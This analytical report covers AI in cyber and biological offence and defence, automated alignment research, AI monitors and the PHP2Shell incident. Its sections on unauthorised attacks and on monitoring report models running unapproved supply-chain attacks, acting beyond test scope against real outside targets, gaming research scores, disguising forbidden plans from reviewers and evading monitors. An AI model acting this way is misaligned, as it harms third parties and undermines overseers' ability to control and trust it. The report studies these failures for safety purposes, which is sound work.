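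DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts as a task any successful finding, patch, verdict on a bug report, or bundle linking these, so $152 is not the price of repairing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about 2,360 successes at $152 each. Many of these must have been repeats, since seven teams were working on the same 63 flaws. The total comes to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team repaired. A single team would have spent less but probably repaired fewer. Even $8,300 is not expensive, because companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting one flaw.

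The winner scored nearly 80 per cent more than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at a university on the winning team, attribute most of the gap in scores to crashes. Two strong rivals stopped making progress partway through, probably because one program filled about a terabyte of disk space. Another team's system ran out of memory and never recovered. Many of the flaws were not especially hard to find. Fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it fail, could find 34 of the 63 without a language model. The AI systems found 22 that fuzzing missed, often by reading a recent change to a program and working out how to trigger the mistake in it.

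The competition tested language models from mid-2025, and newer ones would probably find more vulnerabilities. Better models would not necessarily enable teams to keep a large system running for a week, which several expert teams with generous budgets failed to do. The volunteers who maintain much open-source software lack the staff and money that the finalists had.

### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

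Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler repair tools, one of them Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code. They gave both tools the planted flaws and inputs that triggered each one. Experts then read the patches that passed automatic checks and found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 were wrong, as were 26 of the other tool's 57.

Some of these patches stopped the crash without correcting the mistake behind it. Others blocked one route to a flaw and left another open, or changed what the program did. One patch to an image library removed the flaw but made the library produce the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. The two highest-scoring teams did better than the simple tools, but 16 to 21 per cent of their patches were wrong.

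This limits how much AI can speed up repairs. Claude Code's attempts cost about $120, but checking them took an expert a week. At that rate, a company with 5,000 patches to check would need nearly two years of one expert's time. It could install them unchecked and accept that hundreds might be wrong, but that would be risky for software that runs a ventilator. Attackers don't need a similar review because they can simply test whether an exploit works.

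### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models as attackers. It used to rely on short hacking puzzles, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these are unrealistically simple and represent defensive monitoring poorly. The institute now also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One, "The Last Ones", represents a company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

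Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. In AISI's April 2026 test, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview did better in May and also solved "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before. On 1 December, AISI published results for a much harder range, "Zero Energy".

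| Date of results | Range | Defences | Model | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | none | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | none | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | none | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | none | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | automatic protection, no responders | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
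| December 2026 | Zero Energy | automatic protection, no responders | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | automatic protection, no responders | GPT-6.2 Astra | every completed run |

The earlier ranges had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The model also started with access to the network, so the test did not measure whether it could break in.

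Zero Energy has stronger security, including software on each machine that automatically blocks suspicious programs. It also has no planted route for attackers to find, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The models had to work out their own methods, and AISI had not seen such original research in its earlier ranges. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, which may refer to a single fast run.

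GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, while its successor always succeeded. A cap holding OpenAI at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have kept this attack out of reach, at least with the tools and budgets AISI used. The same cap would have denied Astra to defenders. The cap might also have become less effective over time, because AISI thinks that better tools, bigger budgets or human steering could improve the model's results. In the May tests, models were still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

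### What the ranges leave out

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real network in several ways. No human or AI was watching for intruders. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects login details because it did not work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the network's settings gave the models a better starting position than intended. The models also ran without their usual safeguards. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

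Other omissions made the attack harder. The simulated company had no old equipment and no careless employees, and Haigh noted that its network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies' networks on their own. The test doesn't measure that share, and Haigh gave no number.

The lack of safeguards will be a less important caveat once open-weight models catch up, because users can remove those models' safeguards. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was wider on the ranges than on shorter tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Haigh, using a lag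 of four to six months, expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027. That lag gives defenders less time than the six months to a year in the rule of thumb mentioned earlier.

The tests of defence also leave out slow organisations. Suppose an AI system writes a correct patch in 45 minutes and a hospital takes 30 days to install it. Writing the patch instantly would protect the hospital only 45 minutes sooner, about 0.1 per cent of the total delay. An attacker who studied the published patch to find the flaw would still have a month to use it. The National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can patch. Hospitals that depend on old equipment may be unable to do either.

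### Putting AI defenders on the network

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes a test in which AI agents tried to break into a network while other AI agents strengthened its defences, watched for intruders and responded during the attack. With these defenders present, the attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 per cent, depending on the scenario.

A defence that still lets 55 per cent of attacks succeed gives poor protection if the attacker can try again. At least one of three independent attempts would succeed in about 91 per cent of cases, although a defender who noticed the first might prevent the others. Shutting down a server in a simulation also doesn't interrupt anyone's work, whereas a defender in a hospital has to weigh each suspicious signal against the harm of cutting off patient records, and will sometimes wait for a person to decide.

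More surprisingly, a smaller, specialised model running on the defender's own machines matched the frontier model in several of the study's scenarios, and detected the attacker ten times faster in a complex company network. If this holds in other tests, limiting frontier models would hurt defenders less than attackers who need the strongest model to get in. Defenders know their own network and can prepare it in advance, so their models may need less general skill. But defence also includes finding flaws in software, and a small model that is good at watching a network may still be bad at that.

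### The same model on both sides

A fairer comparison gives one model the same software and asks it to find flaws, exploit them and repair them. *BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, did this with flaws that companies had paid rewards for. When told about the flaws, Claude Code repaired almost 90 per cent and exploited nearly 60 per cent, but it found only about 5 per cent without help. On these numbers, the model was better at defence than attack when someone else had already found the flaws.

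By contrast, in *EVMbench* (2026), by OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, models did better at attack than at defence. The benchmark tests them on smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on just over 70 per cent of the tasks that involved exploiting flaws, compared with about a third for GPT-5, released half a year earlier. In the other two tasks, finding flaws and repairing them, no model reached half. OpenAI suggested that models do best when the goal is explicit. An attacking model can keep trying until it has taken the money, but a model asked to find every flaw may stop after the first.

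Neither benchmark shows whether attackers or defenders gain more. They use different kinds of software, and *EVMbench* tests exploiting on fewer flaws than it does finding. Automatic checks also tend to overstate how many repairs work, as the experts who read Claude Code's patches found. If 38 per cent of the repairs counted as successful in *BountyBench* were also wrong, the repair rate would fall from almost 90 to about 55 per cent, roughly the same as the rate for exploiting.

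Further progress will be harder to compare as models reach the maximum score on a test. Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests attacks. Its next version cannot score higher, however much it improves.

Attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw before they can exploit or fix it, so the same skill serves both equally. In a two-week exercise, AISI used frontier models to look for flaws in a test copy of its own research platform. The models found one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users, and AISI fixed it. An attacker with the same models and access could have found the same flaw. AISI benefited because it looked first, owned the system and could repair it straight away.

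### When the tool attacks on its own

A defender who gives a model access to its network risks the model carrying out an unauthorised attack. AISI reported on 28 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software before its users receive it, so a single break-in can reach many victims. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyberattack filters switched off.

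OpenAI says the opposite about the same two models, describing Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. It cites a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its programming tool. Both findings could be correct, because most programming work gives a model no reason to break into anything, whereas a hacking test gives it a difficult goal and the means to attack. Cyber defence is more like the hacking test, so AISI's result is the better guide to how a defensive agent might behave. In its account of how it prepared Astra for release, OpenAI lists unauthorised action by the model and criminal use as the two routes to severe harm that its safeguards must cover.

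In another test in 2026, AISI found that agents in 10 of 122 runs had gone beyond what the test allowed, and that some of their actions were directed at real people and organisations outside the simulation. It counted 19 cases, though they were not separate incidents. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the cases, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alarm.

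Such behaviour also makes the other results harder to interpret. AISI found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability, and a model that takes a shortcut may score higher than its skill deserves. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests might also miss a dangerous capability before release.

The same product can therefore pose risks of both misuse and loss of control. The model best able to find security flaws in a hospital's systems may also be the most likely to attack the hospital's software supplier. Defenders can reduce this danger by giving an agent access only to the systems it has to examine, but the agent then cannot protect any others.

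### Novices in a laboratory

Tests in biology take longer because people have to do the work by hand. In a trial in the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks chosen to represent the skills needed to produce a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

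These percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few people finishing, the trial could detect only a very large effect. Even if AI had doubled the number of successes from five to ten, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers' combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial help.

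AISI's own studies were more worrying. It found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that models were better than experts with doctorates at working out why an experiment had failed.

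The trial's result is compatible with AISI's finding about written plans, because a good plan does not provide manual skill or the experience needed to notice a contaminated sample. If AI had made novices five times as likely to finish the trial's tasks, about 25 people in the AI group would have done so, and the researchers would almost certainly have noticed. So the models of mid-2025 improved novices' written plans much more than their success in the lab.

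The trial is weaker evidence about the models of 2026. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from no successes to complete success between one model and the next. The help that models give in the laboratory may improve more gradually, since manual skill still limits the user, but nobody has published a similar trial with newer models. By the time a trial lasting months is finished, companies will usually have replaced the models it tested. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities agreed in Singapore, call for more studies that measure how much AI helps a would-be attacker. They also warn that people can consistently get round the safeguards on models with dangerous biological skills.

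### Screening orders for DNA

Making a dangerous protein or virus often requires ordering DNA from a company. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, 2025) tested whether this software would recognise harmful proteins that AI had redesigned to look different.

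At first, the screening programs often missed the redesigned proteins. One of the four flagged only 23 per cent of them. The researchers warned the programs' makers before publishing, and most of them improved their software. After these changes, the programs flagged on average 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the judgment about which designs would work rests on computer predictions, and some of the missed designs might have been harmless. The researchers restricted access to the sensitive details.

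AI helped improve this defence by letting the researchers find the weakness before an attacker did. The defence does not require limits on AI development. But it works only when an order goes to a company that screens orders and has installed the repaired software, and a miss rate of 3 per cent is too high for screening to be the only safeguard against a pandemic.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing sensitive material from its training data. AISI tested this in October 2026 on open-weight models that work with proteins. The filtering reduced dangerous abilities without doing much harm to other abilities, but further training could sometimes restore the dangerous ones. Filtering is a much narrower restriction than a compute cap and would leave most medical research unaffected.

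### How fast each field can be repaired

A software company can copy a patch to a million computers for almost nothing, even if some owners are slow to install it. DNA screening has some of the same advantage, since fixing it at a handful of companies protects everyone their products might otherwise have been used to harm. Most biological defence lacks this advantage. Vaccinating a million people takes a million doses, which factories must produce and nurses must give, and a new pathogen can spread in the meantime.

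Physical work slows attackers too. GPT-6.2 Astra could repeat its attack on the simulated company for $168 each time, without any human skill, while only about nine of the 153 novices completed their laboratory tasks. Software defenders therefore have to prepare for many attempts by many people, but they can recover from some of them. In biology there may be far fewer capable attackers, but one success could do irreversible damage. This favours early barriers in biology, such as screening and filtered training data, even if they are imperfect.

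## Experiments with AI that monitors, tests and aligns other AI

Patching software and screening DNA orders make it harder to do damage, but they don't change how an AI system behaves. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that stronger infrastructure could make some otherwise irreversible losses of control reversible, though at great cost. For example, power stations could have physical off-switches that only people can operate. But people would still have to shut down part of the grid to stop the system, and it might have left dormant copies of itself on other machines. To prevent such an emergency, developers have to build systems that behave as intended and to notice when they don't, and AI might help with both.

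### Why use AI to align AI

To keep safety research from falling behind, Carlsmith proposes aiming for what he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

He argues that an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would qualify as one. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP and use it to speed up the rest of the work. If they could not, they might still be able to build the MVP, which might then find what they had missed. This is a good argument for preferring the MVP to unaided human research, but it doesn't show that either will succeed. Even the best human-level research might not be enough, and people may be unable to tell whether the AI's research is good.

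### Automated alignment researchers

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an AI agent that reduced safety failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported a contest between people and AI on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to train a stronger one, much as people may one day have to train AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as it could with ideal training.

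Two researchers spent seven days improving known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which the copies had not worked on. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. Anthropic tried only one method there, so this is weak evidence that the approach fails on large models.

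The much broader August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy, unsupported claims and leaks of private information. For each fault, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model, in trials that each took about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the results, and the agents could see one another's scores before trying again. They could continue for up to 48 hours.

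The score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closes. If a model gives honest answers 60 per cent of the time before training and 90 per cent afterwards, the method has closed 30 of the missing 40 points and scores 0.75. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each fault and combined the scores with a geometric mean. For three tests, this is the cube root of the scores multiplied together. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.4, compared with an ordinary average of 0.57. If a method brings no improvement on one test, its combined score is zero. The agents therefore gained little by perfecting one test and neglecting the others.

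They found methods that reduced all ten faults. The best methods also helped on tests the agents had never seen, in most of the simulated conversations run by the auditing tool Petri, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but the methods they kept may have weakened other abilities.

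### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults, from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. At roughly $4 an hour per agent, a team of five cost about $130 in model fees over that time, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

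Anthropic illustrates the result with deception, where the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and six people's ideas closed an average of 20 per cent. But the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human idea, so that idea must have closed roughly two thirds of the gap.

Even the comparison between the best human and AI methods isn't fair, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as direct. The people submitted their ideas and could not revise them after seeing the results. The agents tried about 150 methods for each fault, and the highest of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. The scoring was also harsh on single attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the checks on general ability scored above zero, but a researcher who had seen that score might have fixed the problem quickly. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose the tests, AI search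 for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

In 30 further runs, agents started from one of the human ideas, and they did no better than agents that chose their own direction. At least for this kind of problem, agents don't seem to need an experienced researcher to suggest where to begin.

A final trial was closer to the situation Carlsmith has in mind, in which AI aligns a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution closed 65 per cent of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. This result is more encouraging than the failure in April. However, Sonnet 5 was working directly towards the audit used to grade it, and a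 company's full alignment training has to deal with far more than ten faults.

### Research without a score to improve

In all these problems, the agents had a score to raise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on two problems without one. The study was a test of AI research more generally, not a repeat of Anthropic's experiment. One problem was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a model's data no longer resemble its training data. Human researchers had already answered both in papers that were not yet published, so the agents could not look up the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional money for chips.

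The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the experts who wrote the human papers rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer that the agents consulted never accepted a draft and noticed many of the flaws that the experts later found. The agents usually responded by adding caveats to their claims when they should have changed their approach. When GPT-5.6 Sol attempted one of the questions, it made nearly all the same mistakes.

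Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them, but the grades weren't close. The model that did well in the August study evidently does much worse when it has to decide what counts as progress.

Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving known scores. If it depends mostly on improving known scores, AI could speed up capability research well before it can do the harder parts of safety research.

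### How can people judge the work?

People can judge a physics textbook by checking its equations, or by finding out who wrote it and how. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation. Researchers often rely on process-focused evaluation with a human colleague without noticing, because they have good reason to think the colleague is trying to get things right. They have less reason to think so of an AI that learned to produce whatever its graders approved of, so they have to check its output more carefully, even when they could not have done the work themselves.

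The difficulty depends on the kind of research. People can easily see whether a score has gone up, and in experimental science a wrong theory eventually makes a wrong prediction. Carlsmith worries most about "conceptual" research, such as working out which dangers to look for or whether a body of evidence shows a system is safe. People can only think and argue about such questions, and as in philosophy, they often keep disagreeing.

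He takes some comfort from commercial incentives. Companies that want AI to find cures for cancer or plan business strategies must learn to judge work that is hard to check, and their methods may help with alignment too. But companies might develop these methods only after AI has accelerated capability research, when little time is left to use them.

Bowkis and colleagues describe how a safety assessment can be wrong even if every experiment in it is sound. Suppose ten experiments each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the theory is false in a way that makes them all wrongly clear the model, the chance of a false all-clear is at least 5 per cent. Copies of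 one model working as researchers are especially likely to share such mistakes. They may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

A separate danger is that models could sabotage the safety research they are given. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested for this by asking models to act as research assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case in which one undermined safety research. This is reassuring about the models tested, though a model that recognises a test might behave differently in real work. Agents may also behave worse in groups, which automated research usually relies on. Anthropic found that groups of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

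### How one model watches another

An AI monitor receives a record of another AI system's task, permissions and actions, and checks it for anything that breaks the rules or doesn't fit the task. It may also receive the system's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act.

An agent's written reasoning can reveal a purpose that its actions alone do not. In the August study, a monitor reviewed 1,601 research runs, and Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of them. In 26 of these, the agent had submitted the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. The repeated run could have passed for a careful replication, but one agent wrote that it was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

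Reading an agent's reasoning also helps people deal with false alarms, which can greatly outnumber real ones. Suppose a company's agents do a million tasks a day and misbehave in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 95 of those but also flags 1 per cent of the innocent tasks will raise about 10,000 false alarms. A reviewer who can read why an agent did something will get through these much faster.

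The 39 cases include only the cheating that the monitor caught. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the AI researchers it watched, so it may have shared their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts to cheat still tend to show up in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that this may not be true of future models.

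### Written reasoning becomes less dependable

In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI agents, according to Gizmodo. In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning served this purpose, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning is less likely to find what it needs to recognise misbehaviour.

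OpenAI adds that models of this class could evade its monitors, though mostly in tests where it had told them to try. It found no sign that they hid reasoning inside ordinary text, and suggests the danger may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Forkast reports that a measure of models' control over their written reasoning rose from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra. Such control helps developers who want reasoning in a particular form, but it also lets a model choose what to leave out.

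Astra's design may make the problem worse over time. It uses a looped transformer, which passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing the next word, so it can do more of its thinking without writing anything down. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less alarmed by Astra itself than by the prospect that other companies would copy the design and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Such a standard would be a narrow limit on development, since it would rule out some designs even if they made models more capable.

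OpenAI could still be right that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, because a model can behave better and also be harder to check. But when developers can learn less from a model's reasoning, they can be less sure that they have counted every violation.

### AI inspectors that keep secrets

Hendrycks and colleagues suggested AI inspectors that would report only whether a site was following the rules, which could keep technical secrets from reaching a rival. Both sides could agree on a model and a list of questions, such as whether any training run that week had exceeded a compute cap. The model would run on a sealed computer at the site, read confidential code and records, and answer yes or no. The operators would then erase the model's memory of what it had read, which they can't do with a human inspector.

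A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information. Ten answers a week for ten years would release at most 5,200 bits, or 650 bytes. That is about a paragraph of text, too little to hold the technical secrets of a frontier model. A single answer can still be valuable if it reveals whether a company uses a certain method, so both sides would have to approve the questions in advance.

The August study tested this kind of reading on a small scale. Before each run, one copy of Claude read the agent's code and approved it only if it used no forbidden data and no help from a stronger model. Another checked that the code matched the agent's written description. In eight of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, the agent tried to mislead this review by disguising a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, whereas a government hiding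 a training run would be. The same researchers ran both the agents and the reviewers, so the study did not test whether rivals could keep their secrets during such a review or trust its result.

The owner would have to trust the sealed computer to release only the agreed answers. The other side would have to trust that the records were genuine, complete and free of hidden instructions to the inspector. Models' tendency to obey such instructions was one of the ten faults in the August study. Checks on chips and data centres would still have to show that the records covered all the computing at the site. Both sides would also have to trust whoever trained the inspector. If the inspector were an open-weight model, each side could confirm that the other had the same file, but nobody can yet read a model's parameters well enough to rule out a hidden bias towards one side.

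Errors would also be hard to resolve. If an inspector checked 20 sites every week and wrongly reported a violation in 1 per cent of checks, it would make about ten false accusations a year. The accused government would want to know the reasons, but an explanation could reveal the secrets that the yes-or-no answers were meant to protect. People would probably have to settle such disputes under rules agreed beforehand.

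### Can safety work keep pace?

The August study is good evidence that AI can greatly speed up the search for remedies for faults that a short test can measure. Chen and colleagues doubt that alignment will keep improving as fast as capabilities. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked on something for days, so testing a remedy for them would also take days. If each of the 150 trials took three days, five agents would need 90 days. More agents could finish sooner, but they would need chips that capability researchers also want.

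Automated researchers also need someone to find the fault and build a test for it. After its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules. Automated researchers can now work on the fault, which they could not have done before the incidents.

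The experiments therefore don't show that safety work can keep pace with capabilities. Closing 85 per cent of the gap on a set of deception tests is also not the same as removing 85 per cent of the danger. Carlsmith strongly favours automating alignment research but considers restraint extremely important even if the automation succeeds, because rushing the work while capabilities grow quickly would be very dangerous. A limit on capability research would help most with tests that take weeks, since running more copies of a model does not shorten them.

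## The field record of AI in cyber defence

Running more copies of a model does little to speed up a software repair when people still have to agree on it, test it and install it. In 2026, AI companies and their partners reported tens of thousands of possible flaws in programs that much of the world depends on, much faster than their maintainers could deal with them.

### One flaw, from suspicion to attack

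PHP is a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites, including Wikipedia, use on their servers to build pages. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password.

One of the flaws appears when PHP runs out of memory while assembling its internal data about a visitor's request. According to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), PHP may then treat the unfinished data as valid when it cleans up. An attacker who makes a request fail at that point can run commands on the server.

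The developers had known about this problem since 2024, when one of them noticed signs of it while fixing faults found in an outside audit. Nobody knew how to exploit it, so they prioritised clearer problems, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes to add-ons, and they couldn't settle on one. The PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, later called the delay a structural failure, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026).

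On 30 July 2026, the Californian security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools at the Foundation's request. Twelve days later, one of its researchers found a way to exploit the old problem. OpenAI researchers found it independently the same day, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Daniel Card, a security consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, stresses that a person decided where to direct Calif's model.

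An AI agent at the security firm Wiz found a flaw in PHP without being asked to look there, according to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which relays an account in TIME. A Wiz researcher had asked the agent to check whether a weakness in the website software WordPress also affected a rival product. After eight hours the agent reported that it didn't, but that PHP itself had a problem. The researcher assumed the agent was mistaken, and Wiz's specialists needed several days to understand and reproduce the flaw.

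The repair took much longer than the discovery. It needed major changes to the core of PHP, and about 15 people worked on it for weeks, in almost daily contact. The fix came out 71 days after Calif's report. If AI had found the exploit on the first day of the audit, the whole process would have taken 71 days instead of 83. AI tools helped to check reports, but a small group of people judged the reports and chose the fix. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) counts one full-time employee at the Foundation and 14 contractors, most of them part-time. PHP's developers also had to work through more than 100 other reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce.

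Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's developers in private, and everyone involved keeps it secret until a fix is ready. PHP's developers planned to publish a fix on 22 October and sent it to some suppliers in advance. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that on 20 October a consultant posted the flaws' reference numbers on a public forum, unaware that they were secret. A few hours later, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The developers brought the release forward by a day, but the software company Chainguard published repaired versions more than six hours before the official release. Attackers could then compare the old code with the new to see what had changed.

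In *PHP2Shell*, Fastly, a company that filters web traffic, dates the first request from a tool named after the PHP2Shell flaws to 03:59 UTC on 21 October, ten hours before the official release. Amazon had recorded an attempt on a decoy server four days earlier but could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. After the release, the internet company Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes, and eventually millions.

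### Installing the fix

Some public bodies took their websites offline because they could not install the fix in time. The Free Press Journal's *PHP Security Vulnerabilities Explained* reports that Finland temporarily shut down its government's public web services. Australia's national cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice about the flaws.

Censys, a company that scans the internet, found about 42.3 million services running vulnerable versions of PHP. By the morning of Monday 26 October, owners had updated 9.9 million of them, or 23 per cent, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that most of these updates came on 22 and 23 October, with about 4.3 million each day. By the end of that weekend, the pace had fallen to about 346,000 a day.

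Only about 8.8 million of the remaining services could install a finished update, which would take another 25 days at that pace. About 24 million services ran versions so old that PHP's developers no longer support them. Their owners had to get a fix from another supplier, build one from source code, or upgrade, which can break a website. These figures are rough because some suppliers repair old versions without changing the version number, so Censys counts some safe services as vulnerable, and because another 58 million services hid their version.

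Many owners also don't know everywhere they have PHP, because vendors can build it into products without mentioning it. Hal Pomeranz, a computer forensics expert, told Help Net Security that many devices with PHP built in "will never be patched". The last vulnerable machines will probably be forgotten ones that stay vulnerable until somebody throws them away.

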